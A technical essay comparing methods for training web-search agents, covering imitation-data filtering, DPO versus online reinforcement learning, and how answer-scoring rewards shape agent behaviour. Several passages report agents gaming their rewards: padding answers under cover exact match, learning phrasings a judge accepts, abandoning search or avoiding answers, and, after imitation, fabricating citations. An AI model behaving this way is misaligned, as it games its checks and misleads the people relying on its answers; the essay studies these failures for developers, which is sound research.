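Both teams start by building hard questions. The Iris pipeline extracts people, places and other entities from linked web pages, writes a question that connects several of them, and replaces each name with a description. "Where was Britney Spears born?" might become a question about the birthplace of the singer behind a fragrance that Elizabeth Arden released in 2004. The developers keep a question only if a reference model fails to answer it from memory, which suggests that it requires a search, but succeeds when given the extracted facts, which suggests that the reference answer is right.

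Huawei's team applies a similar test in stages. The team first keeps only the questions that a baseline model fails to answer from memory in all of several attempts. The baseline model then tries these questions with search tools, and those that remain difficult go to a stronger agent. The team discards any that the stronger agent never solves, since the question or its reference answer may be faulty.

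The next step is to record teachers answering the questions and filter the results.

| | Iris | SearchArt |
|---|---|---|
| Student models | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Teachers | A strong model that the paper doesn't name | Several models, including Qwen3.5-397B, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max |
| Correctness check | A language model judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Length | A minimum number of tool calls | 3 to 100 turns |
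| Other reasons to discard a trajectory | Loops, unfinished reasoning, exact duplicates | More than 20% failed tool calls, an answer in the wrong language, repetitive reasoning |
| Search results | Left out of the loss | Left out of the loss |

One of the Iris filters detects loops by sliding a window along the trajectory and dividing the text's original length by its compressed length within each window. Repetitive text compresses much more than ordinary prose, so a high ratio indicates a loop, even if the repeated part is long or the loop begins halfway through.

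These filters do not handle trajectories that reach the right answer despite a few bad steps. Liu and colleagues use a second language model to judge each of the teacher's turns. They first prompted the judge to criticise a sample of trajectories freely, then turned the recurring faults into criteria for its instructions. The judge is given the question, the reference answer and a few surrounding turns, and marks each turn to be kept or masked. It can mask at most 10% of a trajectory's turns.

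A masked turn stays in the model's input but doesn't count towards the loss. Suppose the teacher repeats a search by mistake, notices that the results are the same, and tries a different query. If the developers deleted the repeated search, the next turn would no longer make sense. Masking lets the student learn how to recover without training it to make the mistake. This seems sensible, but the paper doesn't compare training with and without the mask, so we don't know how much it helps.

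Huawei's team selects among whole trajectories instead. When several attempts at a question succeed, a judge compares their correctness, efficiency, support from external evidence and diversity of strategy, and the team keeps a small subset. The team also prefers teachers from the same model family as the student, to reduce differences in formatting and tokenization.

Iris then alternates between the two kinds of training. After a round of reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues find questions that the model answered correctly at least once but in no more than half of its attempts. For each question, they take the successful attempt with the fewest tool calls, provided it used more than a set minimum, and train the model to imitate it. Reinforcement learning then resumes from the updated model. This imitation stage is rejection sampling in the Search-R1 sense, because the model learns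 from its own successes. The paper gives no score for either model after its first imitation stage alone, so we can't tell from the final results how much reinforcement learning contributed.

### Whether online reinforcement learning is necessary

Zhou and colleagues argue that developers can build a strong research agent without online reinforcement learning. To build OffSeeker, they trained Qwen3-8B on about 33,000 trajectories from proprietary models. They removed trajectories with tool errors, bad formatting or wrong answers, and used a language model to judge overall quality.

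They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of trajectories. The imitation-trained model made several attempts at each question, and a language model scored them for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues paired each of the best two attempts with each of the worst two, and kept pairs in which the better attempt had a strictly higher score. This gave them about 21,000 pairs. For a preferred trajectory $T^+$ and a rejected trajectory $T^-$, DPO minimises

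$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(T^+) - \Delta_\theta(T^-)]\big), \qquad \Delta_\theta(T) = \log \pi_\theta(T) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(T).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the imitation-trained model, $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's probability for the preferred trajectory, divided by the frozen copy's, grows compared with the same ratio for the rejected trajectory.

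OffSeeker therefore goes beyond pure imitation. DPO uses the model's own attempts, including its failures, but only from a single round. The final agent scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of Chinese questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and was trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5%.

WebExplorer-8B, another agent trained with online reinforcement learning, is closer to OffSeeker in size, and the results of that comparison are more mixed. WebExplorer scored higher on BrowseComp-ZH (31.8% to 26.6%), its English counterpart BrowseComp (14.6% to 12.8%) and XBench-DeepSearch (53.0% to 49.0%). OffSeeker scored higher on the other three benchmarks, including GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants (51.5% to 47.6%).

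These agents had different training data, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of the training method. Comparing the same agent before and after its second stage of training is more useful. Zhou and colleagues list three such pairs, mostly taking the other teams' scores from published reports. The table gives percentages after imitation and after the second stage.

| Agent | Second stage | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
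|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 10.6 → 12.8 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 47.6 → 51.5 |
| DeepDive-9B | Reinforcement learning | 5.6 → 6.3 | 15.7 → 15.1 | not reported |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Reinforcement learning | 24.4 → 35.3 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 66.0 → 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning barely improved DeepDive's scores on the two BrowseComp sets, but it raised WebSailor-v2's by 11 and 16 points. OffSeeker's claim to rival 30B systems trained with online reinforcement learning holds for the original WebSailor-32B on BrowseComp-ZH but not for WebSailor-v2. The table also suggests that the starting model and imitation data can matter more than the second stage of training. After imitation alone, WebSailor-v2 scored almost twice as high on BrowseComp as the finished OffSeeker, though WebSailor-v2 is much larger.

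The stronger argument against online reinforcement learning is the money and time it takes. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 steps of GRPO on an 8B model already trained by imitation. The search services cost about $350, and the run took roughly 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes per step. They estimate that DeepDive's training cost more than $4,300 in search fees and WebExplorer's more than $2,918. Simultaneous rollouts can also send enough searches at once to exceed the services' rate limits.

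OffSeeker puts its equivalent cost at zero, but this leaves out the searches that produced its training data. Its questions took an average of 11.2 tool calls, so 33,000 trajectories represent around 370,000 calls, not counting discarded attempts or those made to build the preference pairs. Still, a team only has to collect the data once, and anyone who reuses OffSeeker's released trajectories avoids that expense, whereas each new run of online reinforcement learning needs its own searches.

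I think the evidence supports a limited version of the claim.

Imitation plus one round of preference training can produce a competitive small agent at low cost, but OffSeeker doesn't rule out further gains from a full run of online reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy and the use of evidence

All the scores above measure only whether the final answer is correct, so a higher score could come from better searching, better recall or luckier guesses.

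The same is true of the filters on imitation data. A correctness check keeps a trajectory in which the teacher searched several times, found nothing useful and gave the right answer from memory. Removing questions that a reference model can answer from memory makes this less common, but a stronger teacher may still be able to answer the remaining questions that way. Requiring a minimum number of tool calls doesn't help much either, because the teacher can make the searches and then answer without using the results.

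The turn-level judge in Iris could catch some unsupported claims, since it checks for reasoning that doesn't fit the agent's actions. But it is given only a few surrounding turns. If the teacher states a birth date in turn 30, the judge may be unable to determine whether the date came from a page in turn 5 or from memory. SearchArt's selection step is more direct because it explicitly takes into account whether external evidence supports the trajectory. Neither method tests whether the teacher relied on that evidence.

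Imitation can even make a model worse at using evidence. MedAgent-R1, a medical agent, fabricated citations more often after its imitation stage. A model can learn to copy the confident claims and references of a well-researched answer more easily than the habit of checking each claim against a source.

The software around the model can also affect how well evidence supports the answer. At run time, Huawei's agent uses a tool that scores the evidence for a proposed answer from 0 to 100, and the agent may give the answer only if the score is above 90. Researchers would need to measure this tool's effect separately before crediting any improvement in support to imitation or reinforcement learning.

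### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions, one with reinforcement learning alone, one with imitation alone, and one with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. A fourth copy would continue with imitation for as long as the third trains with reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a gain after the second stage might come from the extra training rather than from reinforcement learning.

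The budget should include the teacher's searches and computing time as well as the student's. Otherwise the comparison leaves out the most resource-intensive part of imitation. The choice of teacher also matters, so the experiment would ideally compare imitating a stronger model's trajectories with imitating the student's own successful ones.

At test time, every copy should use the same search engine, page reader, answer judge and limits on searching, because these can affect scores more than the training method does. Iris-mini, the smaller of the two Iris agents, scored 64.7% on BrowseComp with no special handling of long searches. The same trained model scored 82.2% when the surrounding program cleared the history and restarted the question each time the context filled up. That 17.5-point gain is larger than any gain from a second training stage in the earlier table.

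Search-R1's comparison with rejection sampling is a fairly close test of imitation against reinforcement learning on short questions. Both methods used the same training questions, Wikipedia corpus and retriever, and the PPO run from the instruct model removes one of the main differences between them. But the comparison doesn't include a stronger teacher or long searches. WebSailor-v2 and DeepDive report results before and after reinforcement learning on harder questions, where imitation is more likely to matter. Both used an imitation stage first, so their results can't show how reinforcement learning would have done without it.

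## Choosing how to score the final answer

Every reinforcement learning run needs a rule that turns the agent's final answer into a number. Search-R1 uses exact match, ReSearch uses token F1, and other teams have a second language model judge the answer. Some projects use more than one method. *SearchGym* (2026), for instance, trains its agent on token F1 but uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge the answers at test time. The choice affects how accurately the score measures correctness, and in some runs it also seems to determine whether the agent keeps searching, or keeps answering at all.

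### Five answers to one question

Xu and colleagues include a rollout in which the agent must say when Nigeria's capital moved from Lagos to Abuja. The reference answer is "12 December 1991". The table shows scores for that answer and four hypothetical ones. Cover exact match, a looser version of exact match, gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.

| Final answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | Token F1 | Judging model |
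|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 1991 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| December 1991 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Probably 0 |
| 12 December 1992 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The capital moved from Lagos to Abuja on 12 December 1991 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes a competent judge with a strict prompt. The prompt in *EG-GRPO* (2026) is typical. It tells the judge to extract the final answer, to write "None" if there isn't one, and to check only whether the answer matches the reference, without trying to solve the problem.

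If these five answers form one GRPO group, the update depends on how each score compares with the group average. Under token F1 the average is 0.59. The wrong date scores 0.08 above it and the correct sentence 0.12 below it, so training makes the wrong date more likely and the correct sentence less likely. Under exact match the average is 0.2, and the correct sentence gets the same negative advantage as giving no answer. Only the judge's scores put both correct answers above the average and the other three below it.

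Exact match teaches the agent to write short answers in the style of the references. This is fairly harmless, but on hard questions most groups contain no exact match, and the agent learns nothing from them. Token F1 provides a signal more often, because an agent that finds the right month scores higher than one that finds nothing. But it also rewards guesses that have the right format. Cover exact match rewards padding, since an agent that isn't sure of the year can list several.

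### Replacing word overlap with a judge

Wan and colleagues collected examples where F1 gives partial credit to a wrong answer or no credit to a correct one. "June 3, 1943" scores 0.67 against a reference of "2 June 1943". "56,000" scores 0 against "56000", and "Second" scores 0 against "2".

They then replaced F1 with a judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, as the training reward for their web-searching 7B agent. The agent did substantially better on average over three runs. An even cheaper judge, GPT-5-Nano, worked about as well.

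The test score calls for some caution because it also came from a Gemini model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the judge-trained agent was trained and tested with similar judges. The researchers checked 100 of the test judge's decisions by hand and found strong agreement. They also compared the two Gemini models on 1,176 answers and found that they agreed on 97.6%. In the 28 disagreements, the cheaper judge was wrong 15 times and the more expensive one 13 times.

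Wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it reinforces whatever caused the mistake rather than just losing a little training signal. The cheap judge was too lenient in only 4 of the 28 disagreements, which is reassuring, but this count leaves out answers that both models wrongly accepted. The rate could also rise in a longer run as the agent happens upon phrasings that the judge tends to accept. Jin and colleagues avoided neural reward models in Search-R1 partly because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale training, and partly because reward models require extra computation.

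A judge has the clearest advantage when a question has no single short answer. Shi and colleagues point out that exact match and F1 work poorly for open-ended questions and questions with several answers.

### How training on F1 collapsed

Xu and colleagues compared exact match and F1 as rewards in their February 2026 study, using PPO and the shorter prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning. At both model sizes, the agent trained on F1 scored lower than the one trained on exact match, both on exact match and on F1 itself.

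| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

In the first 250 steps, before any problems appeared, the F1 agent's answers averaged 2.85 tokens and the exact-match agent's averaged 2.42. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gap to the F1 agent's longer answers.

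The larger problem came later, when the F1 agent's reward fell sharply. To find out why, the researchers split the score into two parts:

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{accuracy when the agent answers}.$$

The answer rate had dropped, while accuracy on the questions the agent did answer stayed roughly level. Suppose, for example, that an agent answers 90% of questions and gets half of those right, for a score of 0.45. If it later answers only 40% and still gets half of those right, its score falls to 0.20, even though it is just as accurate when it answers.

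Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They attribute it to missing and wrong answers both earning 0, which gives the agent no incentive to commit to an answer, so the policy drifts toward the simpler behavior of writing nothing.

Giving wrong and missing answers the same reward of 0 is probably part of the explanation. But exact match does this too, and the run that used it with the same prompt stayed stable. Also, if the expected reward is 0.45, a rollout with no answer has an advantage of about −0.45, which should make missing answers less likely. The equal zeros explain why training doesn't correct missing answers on questions the agent nearly always gets wrong, but not why the agent became more likely to leave other questions unanswered.

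An exact-match run with the longer prompt, which requires reasoning, ended in a similar state. Asked when the first Curious George book came out, the agent retrieved a passage that gave 1941, then wrote "1941" in one think block after another without ever answering. The reference answer was 1939, so the agent lost no reward by failing to answer this question.

### The F1+ reward

The fix that Xu and colleagues propose subtracts a little for each omitted action:

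$$R_{F1+} = R_{F1} - 0.1\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{no search}] - 0.1\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{no answer}].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that searches and answers wrongly now gets 0, one that searches and doesn't answer gets −0.1, and one that does neither gets −0.2. A perfect answer from memory gets 0.9.

With these penalties the collapse disappeared, and F1+ produced the best averages in the table, but its lead over exact match is somewhat uncertain. On the 7B model, the lead is 0.7 points when answers are scored by exact match, and the agent trained with exact match still did better on PopQA and Bamboogle. That agent also trained without the penalties, so the comparison doesn't show that partial credit is better when both rewards penalize failing to answer. With REINFORCE instead of PPO, switching from exact match to F1+ raised the average only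 from 0.437 to 0.442 on the 7B model and from 0.328 to 0.331 on the 3B model.

The penalty for not answering also applies when an agent rightly declines because its evidence is insufficient. The penalty for not searching works against the search penalties that other teams impose to stop needless queries.

Still, developers have a good reason to discourage answers without a search. *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026) reports a run in which final-answer rewards trained the searching part of a multi-agent system. On a fixed set of 1,000 questions, the share of attempts with no search rose from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% by step 400. Exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%, and then to 19.2% at step 500. Meanwhile, the share of attempts that ended with an answer rose to 99.3%, so a developer watching only that rate would have thought the run was improving.

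Exact match can fail badly as well. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) applied Search-R1's reward to an agent that queries a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, through commands with a strict syntax. By the end of training, none of the agent's 3,531 test outputs had a valid format, and its exact match was 0. The paper attributes this to the sparse reward, but it calls its version a reimplementation and not a reproduction, so some other difference from Search-R1 may have contributed.

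### Paying for the search before the answer

*R1-Searcher* changes the reward partway through training to deal with agents that don't search. In the first stage, the agent gets 0.5 for calling the search engine and 0.5 for following the required format, and its answer doesn't affect the reward. In the second stage, the reward is the answer's F1 score, minus 2 if the output breaks the format.

The first stage addresses an exploration problem. An agent that never searches has no successful searches to learn from, however large the second-stage reward for them would be. But the first-stage reward doesn't depend on query quality, so the agent has to learn what to search for in the second stage.

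*R1-Searcher* also compared three answer rewards. F1 gave the best results and the longest responses, while exact match gave the worst results and the shortest responses. This appears to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found exact match better than plain F1.

The two findings may be compatible. *R1-Searcher* combined F1 with a 2-point format penalty, which presumably also applied when the model gave no answer. If so, its reward resembled F1+, which also beat exact match, but with a much harsher penalty. The rewards compared in *R1-Searcher* also used different scales. Exact match and cover exact match gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, whereas F1 ranged from 0 to 1. The format penalty was therefore twice the range of the F1 reward but only equal to the range of the other two.

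### What format rewards do to accuracy

Search-R1 had no format reward, because Jin and colleagues thought that their model already followed the structure well enough. In their follow-up study they tested this assumption with a reward that depends on a weight $\lambda_f$:

| | Correct format | Incorrect format |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | $1-\lambda_f$ |
| Wrong answer | $\lambda_f$ | 0 |

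They set $\lambda_f$ to 0.4 for the 7B model and 0.2 for the others. At 0.4, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.4, and getting the answer right adds 0.6. A larger weight makes the format easier to learn but leaves less reward for being correct. In their tests, larger weights sped up training, but a very small weight had no effect and a very large one lowered the final accuracy.

The next table gives average exact match over the seven question sets, without and with the format reward.

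| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 → 0.389 | 0.312 → 0.382 |
| 3B instruct | 0.325 → 0.334 | 0.336 → 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 → 0.434 | 0.350 → 0.420 |
| 7B instruct | 0.385 → 0.370 | 0.396 → 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 → 0.459 | 0.462 → 0.491 |
| 14B instruct | 0.433 → 0.456 | 0.446 → 0.471 |

Accuracy improved in eight of the twelve comparisons and fell in four, although the study describes the improvement as consistent, particularly for base models. Base models improved in five of six comparisons and instruct models in three of six. Most of the benefit comes from three gains of 7 points or more, all from base models.

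These large gains came mainly on multi-hop questions. With PPO, the 3B base model's score rose from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle but only from 0.406 to 0.428 on NQ. This pattern makes sense because a model that often breaks the format can't reliably make the second search that a multi-hop question needs.

Wan and colleagues tried adding a small reward for giving a final answer, even one the judge marked wrong, and it made almost no difference. They started from a 7B instruct model, which probably had little left to learn about the format.

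ReSearch builds its format reward into the F1 score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that the reward is F1 if F1 is above 0, and 0.1 if F1 is 0 but the format is valid. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore scores 0.1 more than an invalid output, the same gap that F1+ puts between a wrong answer and a missing one. However, a 20-word answer that contains the correct one-word reference has an F1 of 0.095, so it scores slightly less than a well-formatted wrong answer.

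### What retrieval rewards do to accuracy

The same follow-up study tested a reward for finding useful documents. If the answer was wrong but the format was correct and the reference answer appeared in the retrieved passages, the agent received an extra 0.1. This was meant to give some credit for a good search even when the final answer was wrong.

Average exact match fell from 0.389 to 0.340 for the 3B base model with PPO, from 0.434 to 0.419 for the 7B model with PPO, and from 0.420 to 0.410 for the 7B model with GRPO. Only the 3B model with GRPO improved, from 0.382 to 0.385. Larger rewards made the results worse.

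Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already encourages good queries, because good queries lead to right answers, and that checking retrieved documents for the reference answer constrains the search too tightly. The design of the retrieval reward may also have contributed. The agent receives it only when its final answer is wrong, so after a successful retrieval, the 7B agent earns 0.5 more for a correct answer than for a wrong one, compared with 0.6 more without the retrieval reward. On multi-hop questions, the agent also often gets no reward for finding a document that links the question to the answer, because that document doesn't contain the answer itself. These results are evidence against this retrieval reward, not against all rewards for single steps.

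### Rewarding the gain over one-shot retrieval

All of the rewards so far train one model to search and to answer, so a higher score can come from either. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, separated the two jobs. A 7B model searches and selects passages, and a second model, whose weights never change, reads the selection and writes the answer. The searching model's reward is

$$\text{GBR} = \text{Acc}(\text{answer with s3's passages}) - \text{Acc}(\text{answer with one-shot passages}),$$

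where GBR stands for "gain beyond RAG". The one-shot passages are the top three results for the user's original question. Accuracy is 1 if the reference appears in the answer or a judging model accepts the answer, and 0 otherwise.

| One-shot retrieval | s3's search | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (0) | Right (1) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Wrong (0) | Wrong (0) | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Right (1) | Right (1) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
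| Right (1) | Wrong (0) | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Suppose one-shot retrieval, which uses the question itself as the search query, answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the trained searcher answers those 60 and 10 more. An ordinary accuracy reward gives the trained searcher 70 points, but its searching contributed only the 10-point gain over one-shot retrieval.

Subtracting the one-shot score doesn't, on its own, change the advantages in GRPO, because the score is the same for every attempt at a given question and GRPO compares those attempts with each other. For example, if five attempts at an easy question earn 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, subtracting 1 turns the rewards into 0, 0, −1, −1, −1, but the advantages stay the same. The same holds on average for PPO.

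The main change comes from the training data. Jiang and colleagues ran one-shot retrieval in advance and dropped every question it answered correctly. They also dropped yes-or-no questions, because a check for the string "true" would accept "not true". This cut the set from 169,615 questions to 70,286. On the remaining questions, the one-shot score is always 0, so the reward is just accuracy. The −1 in the last row of the table never occurs in training, so nothing directly teaches the searcher to avoid causing wrong answers to questions that one-shot retrieval gets right. As a partial safeguard, each search begins with the same results that one-shot retrieval would use.

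With Claude 3 Haiku writing the answers, s3 averaged 58.9% over six question sets, compared with 51.1% for one-shot retrieval. When Jiang and colleagues gave Haiku the documents that a 7B Search-R1 agent had found, it scored 57.8%. Overall, s3 was therefore about 1 point ahead of Search-R1, but it was 3 points behind on MuSiQue.

The reduction in training is more impressive. The s3 searcher trained on about 2,400 questions in 114 minutes, while Search-R1 took 3,780 minutes on the same hardware. The 2,400 doesn't include the questions the answering model had to attempt for the filter.

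Jiang and colleagues also trained the searcher with other accuracy measures. Training with a judge alone gave 59.6%, with the combined check 58.9%, and with string matching alone 57.1%. Exact match gave 50.5%, slightly below one-shot retrieval. They report that the combined check agreed with human judgment on 96.4% of a sample, while exact match agreed on 15.8%.

That last number is weak evidence about how well exact match works in Search-R1. The answering model in s3 is never trained, so it keeps writing full sentences, and exact match rejects nearly all of them. Search-R1 trains the answering model too, and it learns to write answers that exact match accepts. A fixed answering model also can't learn to guess better to earn the reward, but it can still answer from memory when the passages don't help.

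### What to watch during training

A falling reward curve shows that a run is going wrong. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) counts a run as collapsed if, after reaching 98% of its peak, the average reward stays below 80% of the peak for five steps in a row. If F1 peaks at 0.50, that is five consecutive steps below 0.40. This rule doesn't identify the cause, so developers also need to log the answer rate, the accuracy of the answers given, the share of attempts with no search and the share with a valid format.

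An agent's F1 score can rise while it still uses search poorly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training search agents, describes a run that became stable after its developers fixed a collapse. F1 then improved, but the agent still answered from memory when it should have searched, and made searches whose results it didn't use.

In the table below, published runs support the warning signs for exact match and token F1. The others follow from how each score works.

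| Score | Behaviour it rewards | Warning sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Short answers worded like the reference | Most groups contain no success, or the share of valid outputs falls |
| Token F1 | Words shared with the reference, including near misses | The answer rate falls while accuracy on answered questions holds steady |
| F1+ | The same, with at least one search and an answer | The agent makes exactly one search on easy and hard questions alike |
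| Judging model | Answers that the judge considers equivalent to the reference | The judge's score rises while a second judge's score doesn't |
| Format reward | Valid structure, even with a wrong answer | The format score nears its maximum while accuracy stalls |
| Retrieval reward | Passages that contain the reference string | More passages contain the answer, but accuracy doesn't rise |
| Gain over one-shot retrieval | Searches that help a fixed model answer new questions | Accuracy falls on questions that one-shot retrieval already answered |

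## Teaching the agent to discard poor results and search again

When a search goes badly, the agent has to recognise that the results don't help, work out what is still missing, and write a different query. An outcome reward reinforces these steps only indirectly, because an agent that recovers from a bad search gets more answers right.

### What final answers alone can teach

DeepResearcher reports that its agent, trained on the live web, developed some of these habits without example trajectories to copy. In the cases the paper prints, the agent plans before it searches, checks a plausible answer against another source before giving it, and changes its query when the results don't fit the question. In Search-R1's baseball trajectory, the agent also changes its query, from both men's names to Henry's alone.

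The researchers chose these examples, so they show that the behaviour can occur after outcome-only training, but not how common it is. The examples also can't show that the training caused the behaviour, because the starting model may already do this sometimes. The baseball trajectory also contains a counterexample, in which the agent wrote that it had found Hoyer's birth date after a search that returned the same passage as before.

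### How often searches go wrong

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO and an exact-match reward, closely following Search-R1's setup. They then counted three kinds of failure in the agents' trajectories on all seven question sets: not searching at all, sending the same query twice, and sending an invalid search, such as one with broken tags or only punctuation.

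About 23% of the 3B agent's trajectories had at least one of these faults, and those trajectories did much worse than the rest.

| | 3B, faulty | 3B, clean | 7B, faulty | 7B, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text contains the answer | 43.2% | 64.5% | 37.4% | 67.9% |
| Exact match | 19.8% | 52.0% | 17.4% | 56.9% |

The faults may not have caused the whole gap. A hard question makes an agent more likely both to repeat itself and to fail, so repetition and failure would be correlated even if repetition did no harm. One of the exact-match figures also looks wrong. The 3B figures imply an overall score of about 44.5% when weighted by how often each kind of trajectory occurs, but the paper reports 36.0%. The retrieval figures are consistent.

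Among trajectories that never retrieved the answer, only 33% of the 3B agent's and 20% of the 7B agent's had any of these faults. The rest passed all three checks. An agent would also pass if it changed one word of a useless query and got the same useless passages back.

### Whether the agent recognises what is missing

A more direct test is whether the agent keeps track of what it has found and what it still needs. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, call this search-state awareness. They show a trajectory in which a Search-R1 agent has to name the political office held by two successive occupants of a Scottish castle. The agent writes that it found no such office in the results and can't give a specific answer without more information. Despite noticing this gap, it then answers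 "Earl of Lauderdale", which is a title and not an office.

Lee and colleagues compared their method, SARL, with Search-R1 and with two agents that comment on their results after each search. AutoRefine writes a short refinement of what it retrieved, and ReSeek judges whether the results are useful. Lee's team retrained all of them from Qwen2.5-7B on the same 45,000 questions, with up to 32 turns per question.

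They then sampled 100 trajectories from four multi-hop question sets and had GPT-5.2, which could also see the reference answer, judge whether the agent had recognised the information it already had and whether it had correctly identified what was missing (or that nothing was). A trajectory counted as correct only if it passed both tests and ended in the right answer. SARL achieved this in 42% of trajectories, Search-R1 in 24%, and AutoRefine and ReSeek in 17% each.

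Because the measure requires a right answer, it partly reflects SARL's higher accuracy. Lee and colleagues also report that SARL failed at least one of the two tests 51% of the time, and the other agents at least 65%. Without the answer requirement, SARL therefore passes 49% of the time and its best competitor 35%, which shrinks the lead from 18 points to 14. A 14-point lead is only about two standard errors if each agent had 100 trajectories, and it relies on a single judging model.

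The scores for AutoRefine and ReSeek are also weak evidence of how well those systems work as their developers built them. In these reruns, AutoRefine's training collapsed, and the agent averaged fewer than one search per question. ReSeek's validation scores fell toward zero late in training. Lee and colleagues blame the comment that both agents write on every turn, which lengthens already long trajectories. This is evidence that the two methods don't transfer well to a 32-turn limit, but the reruns don't show how well they work with shorter searches.

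### Why a final score can't pick out the useful query

Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, it needs many rollouts to tell a good query from a wasted one. Suppose a good first query raises the chance of a right answer from 30% to 40%. Rewards of 0 and 1 vary so much that the 10-point difference reaches two standard errors only after about 180 rollouts with that query and 180 without it. With only about five rollouts per question, the model has to learn from patterns that many questions share. More data doesn't teach the model to avoid redundant queries that do no harm, because they don't change the reward.

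Developers have tried to solve this by training the search separately, by giving credit for evidence, and by scoring each search as it happens.

### Training the search before the answer

Wang and colleagues' method, DeSA, trains the agent in two stages. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the text the agent retrieved and 0 otherwise, regardless of the agent's own answer. The second stage continues training that model with exact match as the only reward. The table shows how this changed the 3B agent.

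| 3B agent | Trajectories with a fault | Retrieved text contains the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after stage 1 | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after stage 2 | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

The first stage improved the agent's searches but made its answers worse, as one would expect when answers aren't rewarded. More surprisingly, the second stage halved the share of faulty trajectories again, even though it used only the outcome reward. An outcome reward can apparently improve an agent's searches if they are decent to begin with, so the reward alone can't explain the original 23%.

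Averaged over the seven question sets with equal weight, DeSA scored 0.363 with the 3B model and 0.418 with the 7B model, compared with 0.336 and 0.396 for Search-R1. More than half of the 3B gain comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. The Search-R1 agents in this comparison were trained with GRPO from instruct models. Search-R1's best 7B agent scored 0.431, which is higher than DeSA's 7B score.

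Wang and colleagues also trained the 3B model in a single stage, with half of the reward for retrieving the answer and half for exact match. It scored 0.350, so mixing the two rewards gave about half of DeSA's gain over Search-R1. Jin and colleagues' retrieval reward mostly lowered accuracy, but they gave it only when the final answer was wrong.

Penalising duplicate and malformed queries directly didn't work as well. When 0.2 was subtracted for each faulty rollout in the first stage, 5.1% of trajectories had a fault after that stage, compared with 14.6% without the penalty. But the agent retrieved the answer less often during training, and its final score was 0.347.

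The first stage can also go on too long. After about 50 steps, exact match dropped abruptly while the retrieval score kept rising. Wang and colleagues started the second stage from the last checkpoint before the drop. When they waited until step 100 or 200, the agent took much longer to relearn how to answer, and the second stage was less stable. Developers who use this method therefore need to monitor answer accuracy during the first stage, even though that stage doesn't reward it.

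### Crediting evidence when the answer is wrong

AutoRefine is meant to improve both skills in one run. According to *IG-Search* (2026), the agent refines its results after each search, and GRPO trains it with a retrieval reward as well as a reward for a correct answer. Refining the results lets the agent discard irrelevant text before it reasons further.

The agent's refinement may not reflect the evidence. In Lee and colleagues' rerun, the AutoRefine agent was asked for the father-in-law of Catherine I, an empress of the Latin Empire. It searched once, wrote in its refinement that the name in the documents was Philip I of Courtenay, and gave that as its answer. The reference answer is Philip III of France. To find it, the agent would have needed to identify Catherine's husband and then search for his father.

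Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, use a similar step, in which the agent extracts the relevant evidence from each set of results. I'll call this extract the agent's notes. They score a rollout's answer as

$$R_{\text{ans}} = F1 + 0.1\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{the agent searched and } F1 > 0],$$

and then choose one of three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \begin{cases} R_{\text{ans}} & \text{if } R_{\text{ans}} > 0,\\ 0.2 & \text{if } R_{\text{ans}} = 0 \text{ and the notes contain the reference answer},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

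$R_{\text{format}}$ is 0 for a valid rollout and −0.5 or −1 for one that breaks the format.

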